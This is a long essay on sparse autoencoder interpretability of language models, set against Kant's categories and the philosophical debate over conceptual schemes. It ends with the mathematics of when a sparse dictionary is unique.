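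Researchers have not agreed on a best design. BatchTopK rebuilds activations better than TopK, but comparisons with JumpReLU on Google's Gemma-2-2B gave mixed results on how well the model predicted text from the rebuilt activations. Lamsiyah and colleagues also report a test on artificial data with 128 known features, in which TopK recovered 98.4% of the features when it kept 20 latents per input but only 23.4% when it kept 50. Nobody knows how many latents per input it should keep for a real language model.

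### What researchers settle before training

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues at Google, 2025) describes dictionaries for every layer of five language models from the Gemma 3 family. The table compares some of the choices made for these dictionaries with those made for Claude 3 Sonnet.

| What researchers settle | What it commits them to | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Additivity | Active latents combine by simple addition | Both projects |
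| Linear directions | Each latent contributes along one straight line, and a stronger feature means going further along it | Both projects |
| Non-negative strengths | A latent can add its direction but never subtract it | Both projects |
| Sparsity level | Only a few latents are active at once | λ = 5 for Claude; targets of 10 to 150 active latents for Gemma |
| Dictionary size | There is an upper limit on the number of directions | About 1, 4 and 34 million for Claude; about 16,000 to 1 million for Gemma |
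| Activation function | Only regions of certain shapes can switch a latent on | ReLU for Claude; JumpReLU for Gemma |
| Layer | The dictionary describes one stage of the network's processing | The middle layer for Claude; every layer for Gemma |
| Training text | Features absent from the text have no chance to appear | Pretraining-style text for Gemma, then chats for the versions tuned to follow instructions |

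Some of these choices constrain the result less than they seem to. In the largest Claude dictionary, 65% of the latents never switched on in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million in use. The chosen size was therefore a maximum that training didn't reach. Templeton and colleagues expected a better training procedure to leave fewer latents unused, so the unused latents don't show that Claude had run out of features. The size can still affect which features appear, as can the random numbers at the start of training.

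Templeton and colleagues did not specify which concepts the autoencoder should find, but human judgement did influence their choice of λ. They had no gold standard for a good dictionary. They settled on λ = 5 partly because dictionaries with a low loss at that setting tended to have latents that people could interpret, and they accepted that another value, or a different loss, might be better.

The researchers chose the middle layer because they expected to find interesting, abstract features there. They used the residual stream at that layer, the running state that each layer adds to, partly because it is smaller than the layer of neurons, so training took less compute. The training text can also greatly affect what an autoencoder learns. According to Sharkey and colleagues, autoencoders trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lacked a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while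 those trained on chats had one.

The loss also contains an assumption, not listed in the table, about how one token relates to the next. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) identify it in *Priors in Time* by treating the sparsity penalty as a prior, a statement of which strengths are likely before anyone sees the activation. The loss adds up a separate penalty for each token, which corresponds to multiplying probabilities, as we do for independent events such as coin tosses. Under this prior, the latents active on one token therefore give no information about those active on the next, and about as many should be active at the end of a passage as at the beginning.

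Language model activations don't fit this prior. In those Lubana and colleagues examined, the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in the current token's activation, and the number of dimensions needed to describe an activation grew as the passage went on. The prior is only a preference, so an autoencoder can still activate the same latent on ten tokens in a row if that lowers the reconstruction error. Fixing the number of active latents imposes a stricter limit. Lubana and colleagues proved that if this number is no larger than the number of dimensions in which the activations vary locally, an accurate autoencoder must use different sets of latents for some activations that lie close together.

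One proposed method splits each activation into a part that is predictable from the context and a part that is new, and assumes independence only for the new part. This assumption fits language better, but the researchers still chose it before training.

### Each design assumes a geometry

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) went further in *Projecting Assumptions*, arguing that each type of autoencoder assumes a particular arrangement of concepts and misses concepts arranged differently. Each latent is active in some region of activation space. For a latent to respond to only one concept, its region must contain the activations for that concept and exclude those for all others. The activation function limits what shape the region can have.

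A ReLU latent is active wherever **w** · **x** + *c* is positive, which in a plane means everywhere on one side of a straight line. In the earlier example, suppose the diagonal latent must be on at (0.6, 0.8) but off at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have their own latents. Any line that does this also puts (0.3, 0.4) on the "off" side, so the latent would detect its feature at full strength but miss it at half strength. JumpReLU has the same limitation, because a threshold only moves the line. Both designs therefore assume that a straight cut (in higher dimensions, a flat one) can separate each concept from the rest.

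A TopK latent is on when its score is among the k highest. If the encoder weights equal the three directions, the diagonal latent scores highest at both (0.6, 0.8) and (0.3, 0.4), because halving the activation halves every score. TopK therefore separates concepts by angle and can handle some arrangements that a straight cut can't. But it always keeps the same number of latents, which suits the data only if every concept needs the same number of dimensions. One latent is enough to rebuild (0.6, 0.8), but (1, 1) needs two.

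Hindupur and colleagues first tested this on six clusters of points in a plane, each standing for a concept. The clusters were evenly spaced around the origin, alternately at distances 1 and 3, so the three outer clusters formed a triangle with the inner ones inside it. They scored each latent by its F1, which is 1 if the latent fires on every point in a cluster and nowhere else. ReLU and JumpReLU reached 1 on an outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inner one. Considering all the latents together didn't help much, because three clusters had such similar patterns that a sorting algorithm merged them. TopK did poorly on both kinds, though its best latent picked out the outer cluster quite well.

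The reconstruction error did not reveal this. With enough latents active, TopK reconstructed the points better than any other design, but it did so by using two latents as ordinary axes for the whole plane. These latents describe the points' positions very well but do not indicate which cluster each point belongs to.

In the second test, the researchers placed five clusters, with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions, in a 128-dimensional space. TopK got the error for a cluster below 20% of its variance only when it kept more latents than the cluster had dimensions. It needed 8 for the six-dimensional cluster, and a setting large enough for the biggest cluster would keep far more latents than the smallest needs. ReLU and JumpReLU adjusted the number of active latents to the cluster and stayed below 20% in nearly every case. When many latents were active, however, they used some of the same ones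 for different clusters.

Hindupur and colleagues also built an autoencoder called SpaDE to handle both problems. It measures the distance from an activation to a set of learned points, rather than how far the activation extends along a direction. It then gives a few of the nearest points positive weights that add up to 1. SpaDE scored a perfect F1 on both the inner and outer clusters, and with one setting it matched the dimensions of the five clusters almost exactly.

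The results on real activations were similar but less clear-cut. The researchers trained a small language model on sentences from an artificial grammar and treated the parts of speech as concepts. TopK needed different numbers of latents to rebuild different parts of speech well, and the F1 scores of ReLU and JumpReLU peaked at different sparsity levels. SpaDE's best latents had F1 scores of 1, even though the researchers reused its settings from the artificial clusters and reported the other designs at their best settings. On DINOv2, an image model, SpaDE had the highest scores for all ten kinds of object tested, and perfect scores for a few, including French horns and petrol pumps.

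Hindupur and colleagues studied only concepts that exclude one another, treating them as clusters with no points in common. Their experiments therefore support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that an autoencoder "determines what can be seen at all." They expect their argument to hold for overlapping concepts too, but they didn't test it. Separate clusters suit SpaDE, which looks for nearby points. ReLU autoencoders come from the superposition hypothesis, on which a single activation is the sum of several features present together, such as French, legal text and the name of a city. SpaDE also assumes that distance separates concepts, and in the first test it sometimes split one cluster into two.

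There is some evidence that language models contain concepts of the kinds that cause trouble for some autoencoders, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle and so need two dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues recommend designing each autoencoder around what is already known about how the network arranges concepts. They could do this for an artificial grammar because they knew its parts of speech beforehand. For a large language model, researchers would first have to find out this arrangement, and they can't simply infer it from an autoencoder whose design already assumes an answer.

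## Which part of interpretability corresponds to Kant's categories?

The answer depends on whether Kant's knower corresponds to the network or the researcher. If it is the network, the categories might correspond to its architecture and training, which shape what it can represent. If it is the researcher, they might correspond to the form that a sparse autoencoder requires of features, or to the words people use to label latents. Most published comparisons treat the network as the knower. Papers on autoencoder design and on vocabulary provide evidence about the other two candidates, but comparing their findings with Kant is an extrapolation that goes beyond what those papers propose.

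To match Kant's categories fully, a part of interpretability would have to come from somewhere other than experience, apply to anything the knower could recognise as an object, and be something the knower could not replace with an alternative.

### The network's architecture and training

Lisa Klaassen's *What Kant and Spinoza can teach us about AI* (Engelsberg Ideas) equates Kant's a priori structures with inductive bias, the assumptions that designers build into a machine-learning system before it sees data. Her example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, whose designers built in the constraints of three-dimensional space. This matches Kant in one respect, because the program did not have to learn those constraints from proteins. But Klaassen also treats a model's latent space, the coordinates in which it represents things, as a Kantian filter,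 and a model learns those coordinates from data.

*More than roots* (Laiho and Arstila, 2026) applies a stricter test. It examines predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its errors. The theory includes "hyperpriors", very abstract expectations that guide perception, which an earlier writer had likened to space and time in Kant. Laiho and Arstila think the analogy fails because the brain acquires hyperpriors from experience and can revise them, whereas Kant's space and time are conditions of having any experience. If we extend their test to neural networks, it rules out the trained weights as a counterpart to Kant's categories. Training on data produced even the most abstract patterns in the weights, and more training could change them.

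The architecture is a closer match to Kant's categories, since designers fix it before training. But they could have chosen a different one. Laiho and Arstila also stress that Kant thought the observer makes a contribution and that we can know its basic features without relying on experience. To match this, someone would have to work out from a network's design alone which basic concepts it must use, whatever its training data.

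Klaassen is also wrong to describe Kant's categories as hard-wired. Tobias Schlicht discusses this in his chapter of Kim and Schönecker's collection *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In cognitive science, nativists hold that learning in a domain such as language needs mechanisms specific to it, while empiricists hold that general-purpose mechanisms are enough. Kant's categories are a priori, which puts him with the nativists, but they apply in every domain, like the empiricists' general-purpose mechanisms. Kant distinguished the empirical acquisition of concepts from an "original acquisition", in which the mind produces the categories through its own activity.

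One might similarly say that a network's architecture supplies a capacity and training produces the concepts. But different training data can give a network different concepts, whereas for Kant the content of a category comes from the activity of judging and does not depend on which sensations we have.

The computer scientist Richard Evans deliberately built Kant's requirements into a program, which he describes in *The Apperception Engine* (2022). Given a sequence of sensor readings, the program constructs a theory of objects that persist, properties that change, and general laws that govern the changes. The theory must also satisfy unity conditions that Evans took from the *Critique of Pure Reason*. These conditions rule out so many theories that the program can find a readable one from very little data. Evans derived the categories from more basic relations that the program uses to connect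 its readings.

This program's architecture matches the categories more closely than any other, although Schlicht notes that it treats space, time and self-consciousness differently from Kant or leaves them out. We can learn little from it about language models, which nobody designed this way. Another program could predict the same readings without the unity conditions. A Kantian could answer that such a program would have no experience of objects, and Evans agrees that making sense of the readings takes more than predicting the next one.

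If a network's architecture determined its basic concepts, we would expect networks with different architectures to represent things differently. According to *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025), their representations should converge if the networks discover real patterns. Convergence would be evidence against the architecture as the source of the concepts, but the source could still be something the networks share, such as training on human text.

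M. Beatrice Fazi compares language models with a different part of Kant's theory, his account of synthesis. In *The Computational Search for Unity* (2024), she argues that these models combine many representations into a stable whole, a world of its own made up of the vectors that stand for words and the relations among them. In a follow-up, *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models* (2025), she adds that this unity belongs to a structure and not to a self, so the model need not be conscious. She says she is not claiming that the categories are analogous to computational operations, and she names no counterpart to the twelve categories.

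In *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* (2025), Shane Denson objects to the idea that a model has a separate world. He argues that when we say a model "hallucinated" a citation, we assume it was trying to express something about the world we share. If its world were truly separate, we couldn't recognise the citation as an error. Fazi replies that the error exists only for human readers, and that for the model an output is true if it fits its own representations. This explains why the model does not register an error, but a made-up citation is wrong whether or not a reader notices. Even if Fazi is right, a model could have a world of its own without any fixed set of concepts governing it.

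*Unexplainability of Artificial Intelligence Judgments in Kant's Perspective* (Seo, 2024) uses Kant's table more directly, examining AI judgements under its four headings of quantity, quality, relation and modality. This tests whether a system judges as people do, rather than which concepts it needs in order to represent anything at all.

### The form required of features

The form of a sparse autoencoder looks more like the categories. It is general, it has nothing to do with bridges or languages in particular, and researchers settle it before training. It even lets them know something about every latent in advance. A ReLU latent is on wherever its score, **w** · **x** + *c*, is positive. Suppose it is on at two activations, **x** and **y**. At a point that lies a fraction *t* of the way from **x** to **y**, its score is

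(1 − *t*)(**w** · **x** + *c*) + *t*(**w** · **y** + *c*)

which must be positive because both brackets are. The latent is therefore on everywhere along the straight line between them. This holds for any network and any training text, so it has Kant's two marks of a priori knowledge, necessity and strict universality. Kant's explanation of such knowledge also fits: we can know in advance about things only what we have put into them ourselves.

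But this is knowledge about latents, and the network's features may not behave the same way. It also doesn't hold for every autoencoder. Suppose a TopK autoencoder has three latents and keeps the two with the highest scores. A latent that scores 1 is on when the other two score 3 and 0, and also when they score 0 and 3. Halfway between those two activations, the other two both score 1.5, so the latent is off.

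Hindupur and colleagues explain such differences by describing each encoder as a projection, which replaces a list of scores with the nearest list that the design permits. ReLU permits any list without negative numbers, while TopK also limits how many of the numbers can be above zero. Researchers can work out a design's assumptions about the data from the lists it permits and then choose a different design, whereas Kant's perceiver has only one set of categories.

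Researchers can also measure how badly a dictionary fits. The reconstructions of Claude 3 Sonnet's activations left up to 35% of the variance unexplained, and anyone with the activations can study that remainder. On Kant's account, no part of experience falls outside the categories.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers should treat the units they use to describe a network as an empirical hypothesis, not an a priori assumption. Researchers often start with a favourite unit, such as the neuron, the feature or the circuit (a group of components that work together), and tend to assume that the network is organised in those units when their method gives promising results. Hu and colleagues point out that the features found by sparse autoencoders are not the only way to decompose a network's activity.

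Researchers can test a choice of unit by looking at larger and smaller units. If a single neuron seems to carry some information, they can check whether the other neurons still carry it without that one. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, neuroscientists could still read off details of a task after excluding every neuron that responded selectively to those details. If a pattern across many neurons seems to explain a behaviour, researchers can check whether a few of those neurons are enough to explain it.

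Hu and colleagues present this as the first of five principles, and add a preliminary one about measurement.

| Principle | What researchers should ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Measurement | How much does the result depend on the way we measured it? | The results of activation patching, which swaps activations between inputs, vary with how researchers corrupt the input and score the output |
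| 1. Unit | Is this the right thing to explain the behaviour with? | Changing some single units in image networks does change behaviour, so the neuron is sometimes the right unit |
| 2. Use | Does the network use this information, or only contain it? | Language models can encode grammatical properties that their task does not require |
| 3. Role | What does this component do, beyond having some effect? | Briefly silencing a song area in a zebra finch's brain disrupts its singing at once, but birds recover from permanent damage to the area |
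| 4. Organisation | How do the components depend on one another? | After researchers briefly silenced one side of a mouse's motor-planning area, its activity quickly recovered, but it did not recover in time when they silenced both sides |
| 5. Stability | What stays the same across networks and conditions? | A circuit can keep the same algorithm while different components come to carry it out |

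Principle 0 is close to Kant's view, because it implies that what researchers observe depends partly on the assumptions behind their measurements. But Kant thought that one particular set of concepts was unavoidable, whereas Hu and colleagues hold only that every measurement involves some assumptions. Researchers can therefore check one method against another, though this won't expose an assumption that all the methods share, such as the assumption that features are directions.

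*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) doubts that there is a single right unit to find. Biologists study molecules, cells, organs and whole organisms without having to decide which is the real level of explanation. Interpretability researchers worry about feature splitting, where their own choices determine whether they find a few broad latents or many narrow ones. Williams and colleagues reply that this need not be a problem unless there is one true decomposition. They would judge a decomposition by how well it helps researchers understand, predict and change what the network does.

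Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, think researchers have a definite target because a network's internal computations already contain an explanation of its behaviour. In their view, a researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations. This is a stronger requirement than usefulness, since an explanation could predict the output but get the steps wrong. But more than one dictionary may meet this requirement. In the example of French legal text, two descriptions rebuilt the same activation exactly.

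### Human vocabulary

Researchers usually label latents with existing words. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that these words are not enough, because humans and machines have different concepts. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron" whose activity tracked reasonably well whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in unknown ways. They also cite a project that extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters.

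Their own method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary. They freeze the model and train only the vector for that word, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers, until putting the word in a prompt produces the preferred kind. In one experiment, they wanted a word for answers that the language model Gemma rates as good, so they had Gemma score its own answers and trained the word on the best and worst of them. Gemma's scores averaged 3.8 out of 5 when they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, and 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. The gap is small, partly because Gemma tends to give nearly every answer a 4.

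In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained a word that made Gemma answer in a single sentence, then asked Gemma for synonyms. One of its suggestions was "lack". Few people would understand "Give me a lack answer" as a request to be brief, but it cut the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also worked on a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words "machine-only synonyms".

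They also compared the new words with ordinary English on seven concepts, measuring how far each moved Gemma from its usual behaviour towards the training examples. On average, the new words covered 92% of the distance, Gemma's own longer descriptions of those words covered 83%, and the best one-word synonyms covered 39%. The result for the longer descriptions gives some support to an objection that Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had considered, that we can describe any machine concept if we use enough existing words. They had replied that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine. People already had all seven concepts, which included flattery and short answers, so the comparison doesn't show how well English would work for a concept that is new to us.

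Human vocabulary resembles the categories in that people bring it to the latents and use it to sort them. But people can notice that a word fits badly, and they can learn new words. If grandmasters can learn a concept from a chess program, their existing vocabulary does not limit what they can think. Kant would also have classed "sentiment" as an empirical concept rather than a category.

Labels also conflate two meanings of "feature", which Williams and colleagues separate with a distinction from the philosophy of mind. The vehicle of a representation is the internal component that carries the information, such as a direction in activation space. Its content is what it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A researcher could therefore discover a direction that the network uses and still impose the wrong content on it. Choosing the content is hard even when the vehicle is clear, because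 a vehicle that responds to cats may also respond to cat-shaped things. Philosophers disagree about whether a vehicle's content depends on what activates it, how it affects behaviour, or something else.

### Dictionary entries and empirical concepts

Unlike Kant's categories, which are few and formal, dictionary entries are many and particular. Hindupur and colleagues mention latents for Hebrew script and sycophantic phrases in language models, and for barbers and the shadows of dogs in image models. A dictionary could have an entry for the jazz saxophonist John Coltrane only if the training text mentioned him. In this respect, dictionary entries are like Kant's empirical concepts, such as "dog" and "metal".

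A sparse autoencoder might also miss a category if the network had one. A category applies to every object of experience, so a direction for it could be active on every input. The sparsity penalty discourages latents like that. If the direction always had the same strength, the autoencoder could include it in the constant offset **b**, which adds nothing to the penalty. So the absence of a latent for "substance" doesn't show that the network lacks anything like that concept.

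### What the researcher can see and change

Kant's subject cannot set the categories aside and inspect what is left. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that interpretability researchers are in a much better position, because they know all the weights, can observe the activations exactly, and can intervene at any point and repeat the experiment perfectly. Klaassen's comparison of raw data with Kant's things in themselves fails for a similar reason, because things in themselves are unknowable in principle, while anyone with access to the training text can read it.

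Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that researchers can't see a network's features even with complete access to its numbers. They have to posit features to explain what the network does, much as physicists posited subatomic particles. These hypotheses may be wrong, but researchers can test them.

Categories and dictionaries also differ in what they do to their objects. In a passage that Evans quotes, Kant wrote that the understanding first has to make "the representation of an object possible at all". A dictionary fitted after training does nothing like this for the network, which computes exactly the same way without it. The new words of Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also change nothing unless someone puts them in a prompt. Turning up the Golden Gate Bridge latent changed what Claude wrote, but only because the researchers altered the activations. The difference is smaller for a network with a built-in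 basis, because the basis helps shape what the network learns.

If Kant was right, researchers use the categories whenever they think about a network, whichever method they use. They treat a direction as one thing that stays the same across inputs, and an intervention as the cause of what the network does next. They could continue their experiments without sparsity, linear directions or the word "sentiment", but it is hard to see how they could continue without the ideas of a lasting thing and a cause.

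## Can a set of concepts be shown to be the only possible one?

In "The Impossibility of Transcendental Deductions" (1967), the philosopher Stephan Körner argued that Kant hadn't proved his categories necessary, because he hadn't ruled out alternatives. Even if Kant showed that we can use cause, substance and the other categories to sort what we sense into objects, another set of concepts might do this equally well, perhaps one we can't imagine. Experience then wouldn't require Kant's set. Körner thought nobody could prove of any set of basic concepts that no other set would work.

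Mathematicians have proved that under certain conditions only one dictionary of directions fits the data, but they did so only by limiting in advance what a rival dictionary may look like.

### Körner's three routes

According to Crelier's *Rearguing Transcendentally*, Körner divided experience into regions, such as the external world, the moral and the aesthetic. In each region we need concepts that define what counts as an object and concepts that distinguish one object from another. In Kant's case, substance is the first kind, and time and Euclidean space are the second. The two kinds of concept together make up a conceptual scheme.

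According to Körner, a transcendental deduction has two steps. A philosopher first establishes a scheme by showing that people do use it to sort a region of experience, and then shows that every possible way of sorting that region belongs to the same scheme. Körner thought Kant had managed the first step but skipped the second because he took the mathematics and physics of his time to be beyond doubt. Physicists have since replaced Newton's theory, so philosophers can no longer skip the second step.

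Körner saw three ways to try to show that a set of concepts is the only possible one. One is to compare the set with experience that no concepts have sorted yet. But stating the comparison would already use concepts to sort experience, so unsorted experience is never available. Even if it were, the comparison would show only that this set fits, and others might fit too.

One could instead compare the scheme with its rivals, but that would mean admitting that it has rivals, which is what one set out to disprove. Baird (2003) discusses a related objection by A. Phillips Griffiths, who pointed out that to show a principle holds for every possible form of experience, one would have to examine all of them in detail, which no human being could do.

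The last way is to examine the scheme from within, using its own concepts. Körner objected that this "could only show how the schema functions", not that it is the only possible one. Basmaci's recent attempt to show that exactly Kant's twelve categories are necessary seems open to the same objection, since he starts from space and time as we represent them.

Baird thinks the objection is harmless. If I can show that only my key has the shape that opens my door, I don't have to try any others, including those nobody has made yet. In the same way, a transcendental argument shows what experience requires and so rules out every scheme that lacks it. This answers Griffiths, because one can exclude infinitely many rivals without listing them, but it doesn't answer Körner. We can't find out what experience requires without using our concepts, whereas a locksmith can take the lock apart and find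 out what shape it needs without using my key.

The objection also applies to the modest arguments that Stroud came to defend, which are meant to show only that we can't do without certain beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments* explains that we can judge a belief indispensable only by relying on our own concepts and beliefs. So we may have discovered a limit of our own rather than something any thinker would need.

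### Schaper's reply and Malpas's criticism

Schaper (1974), in *Are transcendental deductions impossible?*, remarked that if Körner were right, we would no longer have to bother with the details of Kant's argument, but she thought this optimism misplaced. By Crelier's account, she agreed with Körner that nobody can inspect unsorted experience or check every rival scheme. But she thought he was inconsistent about the third route, because he held that we can't think outside the scheme we use, yet thought it sensible to ask whether there are others outside it.

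Schaper compared schemes to translations. A translation and its original must share whatever makes both meaningful, and any scheme we can understand must likewise share certain general features with ours. A supposed alternative without those features would be unintelligible, so it wouldn't be an alternative. On this view, a transcendental deduction examines our scheme from within to find the features that every scheme must have.

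Her example of a failed alternative was the idealism that Kant attacked in the second edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason*. Such idealists accept that their experiences come in an order but doubt that lasting objects exist outside themselves. Kant argued that they could not know that order without having experienced such objects. If he was right, their position depends on something they claim to doubt.

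Malpas (1990), in *Transcendental Arguments and Conceptual Schemes*, agreed with part of this. According to Crelier, Malpas thought Körner had confused a conceptual scheme with a scientific theory. Kant did take Newton's physics for granted, but his categories are the conditions that make such a science possible, so the failure of the physics need not refute the categories.

But Malpas also found Schaper's argument circular, because she needs a criterion for what counts as a scheme. If she takes it from our own scheme, she assumes that ours is the only one, and if she takes it from another, she assumes that it isn't. The same problem also arises for the features that all schemes share, since we can ask whether they are the only possible ones. Showing that one rival is incoherent doesn't help either, because the rival and its opposite may rest on the same false assumption, in which case both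 fail.

Malpas thought it equally impossible to prove that there is more than one scheme. The proof would need an example of another scheme that we could understand, but a scheme we could understand wouldn't be truly separate from ours. If Malpas is right, nobody can refute the claim that the categories are the only possible ones, but nobody can prove it either, and Kant had promised a proof of our right to use them.

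### Davidson's rejection of schemes

The American philosopher Donald Davidson concluded in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that the whole dispute rested on a mistaken contrast between a scheme and the content it organises. He called this contrast the third dogma of empiricism, after the two that W. V. Quine had rejected. He thought that even philosophers who believe in a single scheme accept the dogma, because talk of "our" scheme suggests that there could be others.

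Davidson linked schemes to languages. If two languages can be translated into each other, their speakers share a scheme, so a different scheme would need a language that we couldn't translate. He noticed that people who claim to have found such a language usually translate it. For example, the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf said that the Hopi language contained a view of the world that could not be "calibrated" with English, and then used English to explain what Hopi sentences meant.

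Davidson also imagined that we could translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians could translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody could translate Plutonian into English. Plutonian might then seem to express an alien scheme. Davidson asked how we would know that the Saturnians were translating Plutonian and not doing something else. If they told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood their Saturnian correctly.

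Davidson also rejected the idea that an untranslatable language might organise experience in its own way, or fit it. He argued that only a collection of things can be organised, and that we can't speak of a collection without picking out its members by principles we understand. A scheme that fits all the facts is simply true, so a rival scheme would have to be true but untranslatable, and Davidson held that we have no grasp of truth in a language apart from translating it into one we know. He added that we can interpret other people only if we assume that most of what they believe is true. He concluded that if we can't make sense of schemes being different, we can't make sense of there being just one either.

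Critics have complained that Davidson's argument goes too far, because even if no scheme can be completely untranslatable, people might have schemes that differ in smaller ways. But Davidson was attacking a doctrine on which schemes differ only when translation fails. He didn't deny that one person can have concepts that another lacks.

Like Conant, Crelier thinks that Kant's categories don't organise material that is already there, so he doubts that Kant held the view Davidson attacked. He also finds it paradoxical that Davidson's own argument is transcendental. Davidson starts from the fact that we interpret one another and asks what makes this possible, so a refutation of all transcendental arguments would also refute his.

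Davidson wrote that different points of view make sense "only if there is a common coordinate system on which to plot them". Dictionaries for a given layer of a neural network have such a system, because they all describe the same lists of numbers.

### Exact translations between bases

Suppose we write a set of activations side by side as the columns of a table *X*. We write the directions of a dictionary as the columns of *D*, and the strengths that rebuild each activation as the columns of *Z*. Each column of *Z* is the code for one activation. If the dictionary rebuilds the activations perfectly, then *X* = *DZ*. Now take any invertible matrix *R* with as many rows and columns as there are directions. Because *R*⁻¹*R* changes nothing,

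*DZ* = (*DR*⁻¹)(*RZ*)

The directions in *DR*⁻¹, with the strengths in *RZ*, therefore rebuild the same activations. Because there are infinitely many choices of *R*, the reconstruction error can't single out one dictionary. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* that training a linear autoencoder with no sparsity requirement and no more latents than dimensions determines which part of the space the directions span, but not the directions themselves.

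The matrix *R* translates exactly between the two descriptions, so anything we can say in one we can also say in the other. By Davidson's test, they would express the same scheme. But interpretability researchers want to know which directions the network uses in its computations, and the translation doesn't help them find out.

Sparsity can help narrow the choice of directions, because translating from one set of directions to another usually makes some codes less sparse. With the ordinary axes of the plane, the activation (3, 0) needs one active direction. With the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), it needs both, each at strength 1.5. The only matrices that keep every sparse code equally sparse are those that reorder the directions or change their lengths and signs. Results about unique dictionaries therefore always allow for these harmless changes.

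### When a sparse code is unique

For a known dictionary, whether each activation has only one sparse code depends on the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. Directions are linearly dependent if a weighted sum of them, with weights that are not all zero, equals zero. If at most *m* directions may be active at once, every code is unique as long as the spark is greater than 2*m*.

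Suppose two different codes, each with at most *m* active directions, rebuild the same activation. Subtracting one from the other gives a weighted sum of at most 2*m* directions that equals zero, so those directions are dependent, which is impossible if the spark is greater than 2*m*. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026), a textbook that credits the idea of spark to Donoho and Elad, also proves the converse. If some set of 2*m* or fewer directions is dependent, a weighted sum of them equals zero. We can move half of its terms to the other side, and the two sides are then different codes for the same activation.

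Take the three directions used earlier, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). No two of them are parallel, but all three are dependent because

0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1) − 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0, 0)

The spark is therefore 3. This is greater than 2, so codes with one active direction are unique. It is less than 4, so codes with two active directions need not be, and the activation (1, 1) has at least two:

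- 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), with a total strength of 2
- 1.25 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.25 × (1, 0), with a total strength of 1.5

Both codes use two directions, are exact, and need no negative strengths. The sparsity penalty would again select the one with the lower total, whichever the network had used.

Any *n* + 1 directions in a space of *n* dimensions are dependent, so the spark is at most *n* + 1, and the guarantee cannot cover codes with more than *n*/2 active directions. Sparse autoencoders usually stay well below this limit. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) allowed 40 active latents in a space of 768 dimensions, so the guarantee would require a spark above 80, and the maximum is 769.

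But a single pair of exactly opposite directions reduces a dictionary's spark to 2, which can remove the guarantee. Nelson and colleagues cite a finding that trained dictionaries often contain nearly opposite pairs. This is less serious for autoencoders that allow only positive strengths, because the spark condition also guards against codes with negative strengths, which these autoencoders can't produce.

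For large dictionaries, no known method can compute the spark efficiently. Researchers can instead compute the coherence μ, the largest overlap between any two directions of length 1 (the absolute value of their dot product). Codes with *m* active directions are unique if

μ(2*m* − 1) < 1

In the example, (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) have the largest overlap, so μ = 0.8. The condition holds for one active direction, since 0.8 × 1 is less than 1, but fails for two, since 0.8 × 3 is 2.4. Wang and colleagues print the condition with *m* − 1 in place of 2*m* − 1. That version can't guarantee uniqueness, because it holds here for two active directions even though (1, 1) has two codes.

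The coherence test is easy to compute but too strict for the dictionaries researchers use. With 40 active directions, μ would have to be below 1/79, or about 0.013, to pass. Nelson and colleagues used 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions. The Welch bound implies that at least one pair among that many directions must overlap by 0.032 or more. So no dictionary of that size can pass the test, although its codes may still be unique.

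A third condition, the restricted isometry property, requires every sparse code to have nearly the same length as the activation it rebuilds. Checking it means going through every combination of directions that could be active together. A set of 4,096 directions has about 8.4 million pairs, and larger combinations must be checked too.

### When the dictionary itself is unique

A researcher who trains a sparse autoencoder has to learn the dictionary from the activations alone. Even if the true dictionary gives every activation a unique code, a different dictionary might fit the activations equally well. If French and legal text always occurred together at the same relative strength, one direction would be enough to represent both, and the researcher couldn't tell from the activations that there were two features. Identifying the true dictionary therefore requires data that is varied as well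 as sparse.

An example in three dimensions shows how varied data help. Suppose the true directions are **a**, **b** and **c**, pointing along the three axes, and two are active at a time. If we see only mixtures of **a** and **b**, every activation lies in one plane, and many pairs of directions in that plane would fit. Many mixtures of **a** and **c** would add a second plane. A dictionary of three directions with two active at a time must then use one pair for each plane, and the two pairs must share a direction. That direction must lie in both planes, which meet only along **a**, so **a** is settled. We could still turn **b** and **c** within their planes, but mixtures of **b** and **c** would settle those too.

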